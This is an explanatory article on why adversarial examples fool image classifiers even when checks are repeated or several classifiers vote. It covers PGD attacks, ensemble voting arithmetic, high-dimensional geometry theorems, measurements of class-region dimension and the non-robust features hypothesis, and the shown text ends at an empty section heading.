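# Why adversarial examples survive repeated checks and ensembles of neural network classifiers

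## Adversarial examples and the idea of checking twice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), reprints the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labeled the original correctly, but after faint changes to the pixels it labeled the picture "gibbon" with high confidence. A person sees the same panda both times. Researchers have also built such inputs for speech recognizers, spam filters and malware detectors, but nearly all the controlled evidence comes from image classifiers.

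An odd mistake by an image classifier would matter little if a second check caught it. We could run the classifier again, shift the image slightly, or take a majority vote among several classifiers. Such checks are usually sound, but they fail against adversarial examples more often than intuition suggests. The reason depends on what a classifier computes and how an attacker exploits that computation.

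### Scores and gradients

An image classifier turns a list of numbers into a list of scores. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, truck and so on), has 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per picture. The network passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition, using weights set during training, and a last step turns the result into ten positive scores that sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest score. People tend to read a score of 0.95 for "cat" as 95% confidence, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that such answers are right 95% of the time.

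Training uses a loss, which measures how bad a set of scores is. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the correct class's score, which is zero when that score is 1 and grows without limit as the score falls toward 0. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, but one can also keep the weights fixed and adjust the picture. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. An OpenAI explainer describes how attackers use gradients to find the direction that raises the "cat" score for a picture of an airplane, then change the picture slightly in that direction.

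### The budget, and two kinds of accuracy

The problem of adversarial examples is meaningful only if the change to the image is limited, since anyone could get a panda mislabeled by painting a gibbon over it. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and setting it requires a way to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

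For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, about 3% of the full range in either direction. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image independently. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 1.74, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

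Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of pictures for which the classifier correctly labels both the original and every altered version inside the budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, includes for comparison a network with ordinary training, which has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy. The leader of its CIFAR-10 table was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The best defended model known on this benchmark still gives a wrong answer on about a quarter of the pictures under changes that most people would not notice.

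Nobody can check every altered version. With whole-number pixel values there are roughly 17 choices for each of 3,072 numbers, or about 10^3780 pictures inside one budget. Testers search for a wrong answer instead, and the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the budget, moves every pixel value a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats. In symbols:

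$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original picture, x^t the altered one after t steps, y the correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, α the step size and S the set of allowed perturbations. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and Π does the pulling back. (The method climbs the loss; the name comes from treating this as a descent on the loss's negative.)

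PGD's reputation rests largely on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They started the attack from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Results on their own defended CIFAR-10 network illustrate the conjecture's limits. Its accuracy was 56.1% after a single large gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The stronger set of attacks used by RobustBench gives 44.04% for a model from the same work. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, a measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed.

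### How the phenomenon came to light

Research on errors of this kind began before modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could generate the errors by optimization. Biggio and colleagues generated them for several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", generated them for the deep networks that had recently become dominant in image recognition.

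Szegedy's group tested whether tiny changes to an image could fool a network by searching for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make it output a wrong label of their choosing. The search succeeded reliably. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. The group had expected a network that generalizes well to withstand such changes, since they are too small to turn one kind of object into another.

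*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarized earlier findings that a variety of classifiers often mislabeled the same altered picture, even when they had different architectures or had learned from different subsets of the training data. An example transfers when it is crafted on one model and also fools another, so a second classifier may repeat the first one's mistake. If these mistakes were accidents of one network's weights, they should not carry over like this. Transfer also helps attackers who lack access to the target model's weights. PGD is a white-box attack, so it needs those weights to compute the model's gradient. An attacker without them can train a surrogate model, attack the surrogate, and submit the result to the target. How often this works varies a good deal with the models involved.

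### Four ways to check

Suppose a classifier has produced a label and its operator wants some protection against the label being wrong.

The simplest check is to run the same model on the same input again, which accomplishes nothing for an ordinary classifier. The weights and the input are fixed, so the scores come out the same, apart from rounding in the last digits on some hardware. A panda image classified as "gibbon" once will be classified as "gibbon" every time. A second look helps people because it differs from the first: their eyes land somewhere else, or the light has changed. A deterministic program, one with no random step, has no such variation unless someone adds it.

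One way to build in a second check is to classify altered copies of the image. The operator crops or resizes the picture, adds random noise, or passes it through a denoising model, and then classifies the result, perhaps averaging over many copies. The hope is that an adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so a small change will spoil it. Defenses that make a fresh random choice each time are called randomized defenses, and cleaning the input first is called purification.

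Alternatively, the operator can leave the picture unchanged, run other models on it, and average their scores or count their votes. Such a group of models is called an ensemble. The hope is that the networks have different weaknesses, so a picture built to fool one won't fool the others.

The remaining check is to give the same viewer more time. Wiyatno and colleagues cite evidence that images that fool neural networks also fool people who see them only briefly, while people seem to be immune under normal viewing conditions. The equivalent for a network is to do more computation on a single input before giving a label.

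Working systems combine such checks. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages in which several models examine different aspects of a page's image, and human analysts review the cases the models are unsure about. Among 4,600 of these uncertain cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by using gradients. The detector flagged these 100 as doubtful, which is some evidence that checking helps, but the count excludes pages that fooled the models outright.

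### Why a vote ought to work

The case for a vote is a piece of arithmetic, and a good one. Take five models, each wrong on 10% of inputs, and suppose their errors are independent, so that one model's mistake on a picture has no bearing on whether the others err. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong together:

$$10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.0086$$

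The first term covers the ten ways of picking which three models fail, the second the five ways of picking four, and the last the case where all five fail. The majority vote is wrong on 0.86% of inputs, less than a tenth of each model's error rate. With seven models, it is wrong on 0.27%. Condorcet worked out the general result for juries in 1785: as long as each voter is right more than half the time and the voters are independent, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks toward zero as the jury grows. *Ensembles of Classifiers* uses the same example of five models with 10% error to motivate the technique. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, compares an ensemble to a consultation of medical experts, and notes that entries that combine several classifiers win most machine learning competitions.

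If each model still has a 10% error rate, but half of its errors fall on inputs that all five get wrong, then the vote is wrong on at least 5% of inputs. If the remaining errors are independent, they add only about 0.13%, for a total of about 5.1%, six times the earlier figure. Adding more models of the same kind reduces the 0.13% but not the 5%.

*When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) gives a rule of thumb: a large collection of classifiers whose errors have pairwise correlation λ behaves roughly like 1/λ independent ones. The rule is only approximate because its derivation applies the central limit theorem outside its usual conditions. In the example above, the correlation is 0.47, so a hundred such models would behave like about two independent ones.

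A majority vote can have a higher error rate than its members. Suppose five models each err on 10% of inputs, and whenever any of them errs, exactly three err together. Over 100 inputs the models make 50 mistakes in total, enough for 16 wrong majorities, so the vote errs on about 16% of inputs. As the textbook proves, the vote's error never exceeds twice the members' average, because a majority can be wrong only when at least half the members are.

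### Two assumptions

The first assumption behind the 0.86% is that errors are independent, which can fail even without an attacker. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that shortfall may come from weak models outvoting strong ones. But when models missed a question, those that missed it picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which would be unlikely if their mistakes were independent. For image classifiers, the transfer of adversarial examples between models similarly suggests that errors are not independent.

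The second assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the 10% error rate still applies when an attacker chooses the inputs. That rate is an average over pictures that nobody chose for their effect on the model. The ordinary network on the leaderboard misclassifies about 5% of such pictures, but an attacker who can search for altered versions near each picture can fool it on all of them. Once error rates under attack pass one half, the jury arithmetic reverses and voting makes errors more likely. If an altered picture has a 60% chance of fooling each of five models, even independently, it fools the majority 68% of the time.

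An attacker who knows about the checks can design the picture to get past them, which is called an adaptive attack. The models, the altered copies and the vote together still form a function from pictures to labels, and PGD or a similar method can search that function much as it searches a single network. The defense then fails if any picture within the budget gets past the whole system. The 0.86% is an average over pictures that no attacker chose, so it doesn't show whether such a picture exists.

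## Why almost every input has an error nearby

An attacker can make an ordinary network misclassify practically every test picture with a change within the usual budget, while random changes of the same size usually leave the label the same. Much of the explanation is that a picture has thousands of pixel values, and a space with thousands of dimensions behaves differently from the three-dimensional space we are used to.

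### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a fixed weight, adds the products, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker can raise the total most by increasing every value with weight +1 and decreasing every value with weight −1. Each change then adds about 0.031 to the total, so together they add 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.

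If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the changes mostly cancel. The total shift in the score has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7. The chosen perturbation shifts the score by about 96, which is √3072 ≈ 55 times as far, even though both perturbations alter every value by the same amount and so are equally large in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If pixel values vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the signs of the weights follow no pattern, the score of an unaltered picture typically varies by about 14. The random shift is small compared with that variation, while the chosen shift is about seven times as large.

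Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* on this arithmetic. With n pixel values and an average weight of size m, changing each value by at most ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed. Neural networks are not linear, but their designers use components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow's group therefore expected one step along the sign of the gradient to fool them. They tried it on MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. A network built from linear pieces misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

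The same experiments tested whether training on random changes would teach a network to ignore perturbations of the same size. A similar network, trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits. Random changes barely affect the weighted sums inside the network, so training on them gives it almost nothing to correct.

Two later lines of work count against the linear account as a full explanation. A network of this type computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its altered version lie on different pieces, whereas the linear account, taken literally, would put them on the same one. It also reports that the gradient-sign direction crosses more creases than a random direction does. Salvatore and colleagues add that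 one step should be the best possible attack on a linear function, but repeated small steps do clearly better on real networks. Consistent with this, the defended network of Mądry and colleagues lost more accuracy to many small steps than to one large one.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed instead that the boundary between classes tilts so that it runs close to the data along directions in which natural pictures hardly vary. These objections refute the claim that networks are linear around each picture. They weaken the addition argument less, because it only requires most of the thousands of small effects to keep their direction over a distance of 8/255.

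An attacker doesn't need full control over the perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an attacker restricted to m randomly chosen directions out of d. Against a linear classifier, this attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With only 1% of the directions available, the perturbation has to be about ten times as long, which in image problems may still be too faint to notice.

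### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the same geometry in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to predict the distance to the nearest error. Suppose we add noise to a picture, drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the boundary between the right answer and the wrong ones is flat and lies at ℓ2 distance d from the picture.

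Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, since movement parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. That part is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy copy lands on the wrong side when that number exceeds d. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, the error rate in noise is

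$$\mu = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to an input, the distance from the input to the nearest error equals σ times the normal quantile of the classifier's accuracy under that noise. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the quantile is 2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The formula doesn't include the number of pixel values, n, but a typical noise vector has length σ√n, so it gets longer as n grows. With three pixel values its length is 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. With 3,072 it is 5.54, about 24 times that distance, yet 99% of the noisy copies still get the right label. An operator who classified a hundred noisy copies of a picture would see about one mistake, even though an attacker could cause a mistake with a change about 1/24 as long as the noise.

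Ford and colleagues then compared real networks with the flat-boundary prediction. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained with added noise on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most pictures fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

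Predictions that assume a flat boundary are less accurate for single images. On an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were labeled "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. When the search could end at any wrong class, it found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern at all. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, because its boundary was far from flat.

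If the relationship holds, a network that makes many mistakes in noise must have errors close by, and these mistakes are hard to eliminate. Ford's group trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with noise of σ up to 0.15. At that noise level, it labeled 99.9% of the training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the test pictures. For a picture with an error rate of 22.5% at σ = 0.15, the formula puts the nearest error at 0.11. One kind of certificate uses the same formula. The gap between 0.23 and 5.5 is also why a classifier can pass a noise test and fail against an attacker.

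### Theorems that cover every classifier

The derivation above assumed a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a slightly different result without that assumption. If a region of errors of any shape contains a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1−μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors farthest from the typical noisy copy. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture at their center, which could in principle have no errors nearby. On the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the distances from noisy copies to errors were close to this limit.

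In a high-dimensional space, almost all the probability lies close to any region that holds a substantial share of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Several groups have applied it to images, and their results differ mainly in what they assume about the data.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem simple enough to analyze exactly. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

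The group proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, whatever the classifier's design. With 1% error in 500 dimensions, that is about 0.10. They trained 60 networks of three designs, one of them with 29 million parameters, and all came close to the limit. The theorem allows a classifier with no errors, and a small network with a form suited to spheres learned the task perfectly from unlimited data. When the group trained the same network on only a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 numbers that set the shape of its boundary were wrong. The effects of the wrong numbers averaged out on random points, but an attacker could cause an error by moving a point in the directions those numbers control.

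The data in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, are closer to real pictures. They fill a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and the class may have any distribution as long as its density never exceeds some number U. (A density of 1 everywhere means the class is spread evenly over the cube.) Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either misclassified or has an error within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

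$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For U = 1 and ε = 1 that is 99.97%, although with 3,072 pixel values the cube's longest diagonal is 55. The result depends heavily on U. If the pictures of a class filled only a cube half as wide in every direction, U would be 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, ten times the longest change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. For perturbations limited in the ℓ∞ norm, the formula guarantees nothing at 8/255 even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that this weakness is not an artifact of their proof, since some regions of the cube nearly match the bound.

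Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth generator turns d random normal numbers into each picture. L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a small change in those numbers. If no class takes up more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier at least 83% of the pictures have an error within distance 2L. With L = 1, a typical picture has length about √d, so a perturbation of length 2L is 20% of the picture's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. By the same theorem, if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures, a single perturbation of length at most 2L fools both on at least 83% − 2δ of the pictures. When δ is small, a second classifier adds little protection, because accurate classifiers must put their boundaries in nearly the same places.

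Networks can have nearby errors before any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also uses an isoperimetric inequality to prove that such errors exist in a standard type of image network with random weights, for any fixed number of layers and any width.

### People and the premises

A theorem that nearby errors are unavoidable for every classifier also applies to people labeling pictures. People label pictures correctly under nearly all perturbations of the size considered here, so the theorem's premises cannot all hold for photographs at that size of perturbation.

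Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a classifier resists ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on inputs scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, then at least one class has nearly all its probability inside a region whose volume includes a factor of e^(−nε), where n is the number of input dimensions. For 3,072 pixel values and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 10^−133. Volume shrinks similarly in a ball, where removing an outer shell one tenth of the radius thick leaves only about 10^−141 of the volume in 3,072 dimensions. A robust classifier needs the pictures of some class to lie inside such a small core, far from the boundary. The paper also proved the converse, that a robust classifier exists when each class concentrates on its own region and the regions are well separated, although the proof gives no general method for finding it.

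Photographs plausibly meet this condition, since neighboring pixels resemble each other and almost all random arrangements of pixel values look like noise. If they do, the number U in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is extremely large, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for small ε. Fawzi and colleagues similarly concluded that if human vision is robust, their own premise is false, because no smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can describe natural images.

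In experiments, networks' errors are also much closer to their inputs than the theorems imply they must be. Fawzi and colleagues used a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100. Their bound implies that, for any classifier, a quarter of the pictures have an error within 10% of the picture's length. The actual distance was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the other digits. A real network with 0.7% error had its nearest mistakes at 1.3. A classifier could therefore make about as many mistakes as that network and still keep them five times as far away.

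Dimension by itself matters less than the linear account suggests. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and networks trained in the ordinary way were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. But they also proved that enlarging the digits doesn't change the best achievable robustness relative to the length of the image vectors. If every classifier has errors within some distance on the original digits, every classifier has errors within twice that distance on digits of double the width and height, whose vectors are also twice as long. Adversarially trained networks matched this prediction. Networks were also far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, where the pictures are more varied, than on the doubled digits, although the images have nearly the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136).

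In high dimensions, an error can be close to a picture in one direction while random changes to the picture miss it. The errors near photographs must come from something about what networks learn, because high dimension alone doesn't force a classifier to have them.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues approached that question in March 2026 by studying every picture a network would classify as a given class. Their "perceptual manifold" for the class "cat", for example, is the set of all possible 32 by 32 pixel pictures to which the network gives a cat score above 0.9. Most of these pictures are in no dataset, and for an ordinary network nearly all of them look like static.

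To sample from this set, they started from a picture with pixel values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the logarithm of the cat score, moved the picture a small step in the direction that raised it, clipped any pixel value that left the range from 0 to 1, and repeated until the score passed 0.9. They collected up to a million samples per class. More robust networks sometimes needed extra noise or momentum to reach that score, and for two combinations of network and class the search never succeeded.

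They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy, in two ways. The participation ratio starts from the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

One estimate equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. The other compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbor with its distance to the second nearest. The closer the ratio of these distances is to 1, the higher the estimated dimension. This method greatly underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so the group treats its results as lower bounds.

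The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for the natural pictures of a class. The neighbor method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. On ImageNet, the figure was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, showed the same pattern at full image size. Its figure was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

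The authors infer that the region a network assigns to a class fills so much of image space that every picture lies close to it. They support the step from dimension to distance with a toy model. Replace the region by an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions, centered at a random point of the cube, and ask how far a random picture is from it. The difference between two random pixel values has variance 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance on average. In the other d directions, the random picture lies about √(d/6) from the center, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's typical radius R counts:

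$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2$$

With D = 3,072 and the chosen radii, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Two random points in the cube have a squared distance of 512 on average.

The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, while a perturbation within the usual budget has a length of at most 1.74. A region can fill all 3,072 dimensions and still be out of an attacker's reach, depending on its exact shape and extent.

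Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions by both estimates, and the most robust ones had a participation ratio of about 250. The squared distance from a random starting picture to the region rose from near zero for the networks with the highest dimensions to about 600 for those with the lowest. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated closely with the distances from noise. On ImageNet, higher robust accuracy also went with lower dimension. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, samples from a few classes were recognizable to people. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, and the participation ratios of these classes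 were 140, 133 and 80.

### Whether starting from noise inflates the dimension

The starting pictures explain the figure of 3,060 more simply than a vast region with its own shape does. They are uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so a million of them have a participation ratio of 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063 before any gradient step. The ordinary network's region lies at almost zero distance from these pictures, so the search barely moves them and their participation ratio hardly changes.

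Other measurements by the same group fit this reading. For ordinary networks, the samples have nearly equal variance in every direction, close to 0.1, compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) for uniform noise. Their frequency spectrum is also flat, like that of white noise. If the search started from photographs, the samples would stay near the photographs and should have a participation ratio of around 10 for the same network and class. The group checked that the participation ratio levels off as the number of samples grows, but did not change the starting pictures in that check.

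Part of the gap between 3,060 and 10 comes from comparing different kinds of sets. A network's scores change continuously with the picture, so if one picture has a cat score above 0.9, every picture close enough to it does too, in all 3,072 directions. The region of such pictures therefore has full dimension in the strict mathematical sense, whether or not the network is robust. The same is true of the pictures people see as cats, because a person still sees a cat when any pixel of a cat photograph changes slightly. The natural figure of 10 to 20 describes a collection of photographs, which is much smaller than the set of all pictures a person would confidently call a cat.

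The measurement does establish that an ordinary network's region for any class comes very near almost every random picture. Goodfellow and colleagues had found signs of this in 2014 with a cruder method. They moved random noise images one gradient step toward a chosen CIFAR-10 class and got at least 50% confidence in that class 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes.

The bias should also be weaker for robust networks, where the finding is most interesting, because the search has to move far from the noise and the samples end up with a participation ratio of a few hundred. Every network starts from the same noise, so the differences between networks come from the networks themselves. The ranking of the 18 is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 3,060. A method whose result doesn't depend on the starting points would give stronger evidence. *What does a deep neural network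 confidently perceive?* (2022), an earlier study of the same kind of region, drew on a theorem by Gordon about when random slices through a space miss a given set. If even low-dimensional random slices reliably hit a region, it must be large by a measure that doesn't depend on uniform noise.

### What the correlation can show about cause

Salvatore and colleagues think adversarial examples arise because class regions have high dimension, and they expect networks to remain vulnerable until that dimension falls. The results from the 18 networks are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with lower dimension being a by-product of robustness. Adversarial training, the dominant defense, moves the region for "cat" away from pictures of dogs and trucks. Distances from photographs and distances from noise are closely correlated, so the training probably moves the region away from random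 noise as well. The search must then move the noise farther to reach the region, which lowers the measured dimension.

One of the networks seems to conflict with the claim that low dimension is a precondition for robustness. It has 43.21% robust accuracy, most of the way from 0% to the best known result, but the participation ratios of its classes range from 1,397 for dog to 3,016 for frog. A network can evidently gain a lot of robustness while the participation ratio stays close to its maximum for some classes.

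None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its class regions. The paper cites this as support for its hypothesis, since the pattern appeared without being built in, but it also means that nobody tested the supposed cause by changing it. A direct test would train networks to reduce the dimension of their class regions without showing them adversarial examples, then measure robust accuracy with strong attacks. A rise well above zero would suggest that the dimension is a cause, while accuracy near zero would suggest that it is another consequence of keeping errors away from pictures.

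## Patterns that classifiers learn and people do not see

Geometry explains why a picture has errors nearby, but not why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another that was trained separately. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice, which predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change. A network trained only for accuracy will use such patterns, and two networks trained on similar photographs will use similar ones.

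### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

The definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, which means that for some ρ above zero

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho.$$

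It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has done the worst possible damage within the allowed set of perturbations Δ(x), so that for some γ above zero

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0.

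A made-up example shows how one feature can do both. Suppose that each of the 3,072 pixel values in one class is on average 0.01 above or below 0.5, following a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, and that the other class has the reverse pattern. Nobody would see a difference of 0.01 in pixel values that vary by 0.25 from picture to picture. But the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its sign in the pattern, averages about 31 above its midpoint for one class and 31 below it for the other. If the values vary independently, this sum has a spread of about 14, the same as the linear classifier's score in the earlier example, and the side of the midpoint it falls on gives the right class 98.7% of the time. The attacker also shifts the sum by the same amount as in that example, 96, which turns +31 into −65. The feature's usefulness is 0.91 before the attack and −1.95 after it.

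Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not. Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst altered version of each picture, so relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss.

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one can produce a function that meets the definition. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such artificial combinations, but reply that a network trained on fragile patterns of that kind could not label new pictures correctly, whereas the networks in their experiments could.

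### Training on labels that look wrong

In the first experiment, the label of each training picture matched only its perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a new target class, ran 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that made the network output that class, and stored the altered picture with the target class as its label. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, less than a third of the length that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. To a person, the resulting collection looks like the original photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on the unaltered test pictures with their true labels.

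In one version of the experiment, the target class was random. What a person sees in these pictures is therefore almost unrelated to the label, so the new network could learn to predict the label only from the perturbations. It scored 63.3% on the real test pictures, where guessing would give 10%. The test pictures contain no perturbations, so whatever the network learned from the perturbations must also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

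In the other version, each class got the label of the next class on the list, so every dog had the label "frog". This is a harder test, because a network that learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test set a frog. The new network labeled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly and gave the shifted label to 16.2%. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with shifted ones.

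As a control, they rebuilt the collections with an adversarially trained network, which small perturbations seldom fool. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. With shifted targets, the new network gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, as expected if it could learn only from the visible content.

Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) raised the possibility that the perturbations carry faint traces of visible features of the target class. Such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. This weakens the evidence from that version but doesn't overturn it, since most of the accuracy is left unexplained. The shifted version is less open to this objection, because any trace of the target class there competes with the full-strength visible features of another class.

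### Training on filtered pictures

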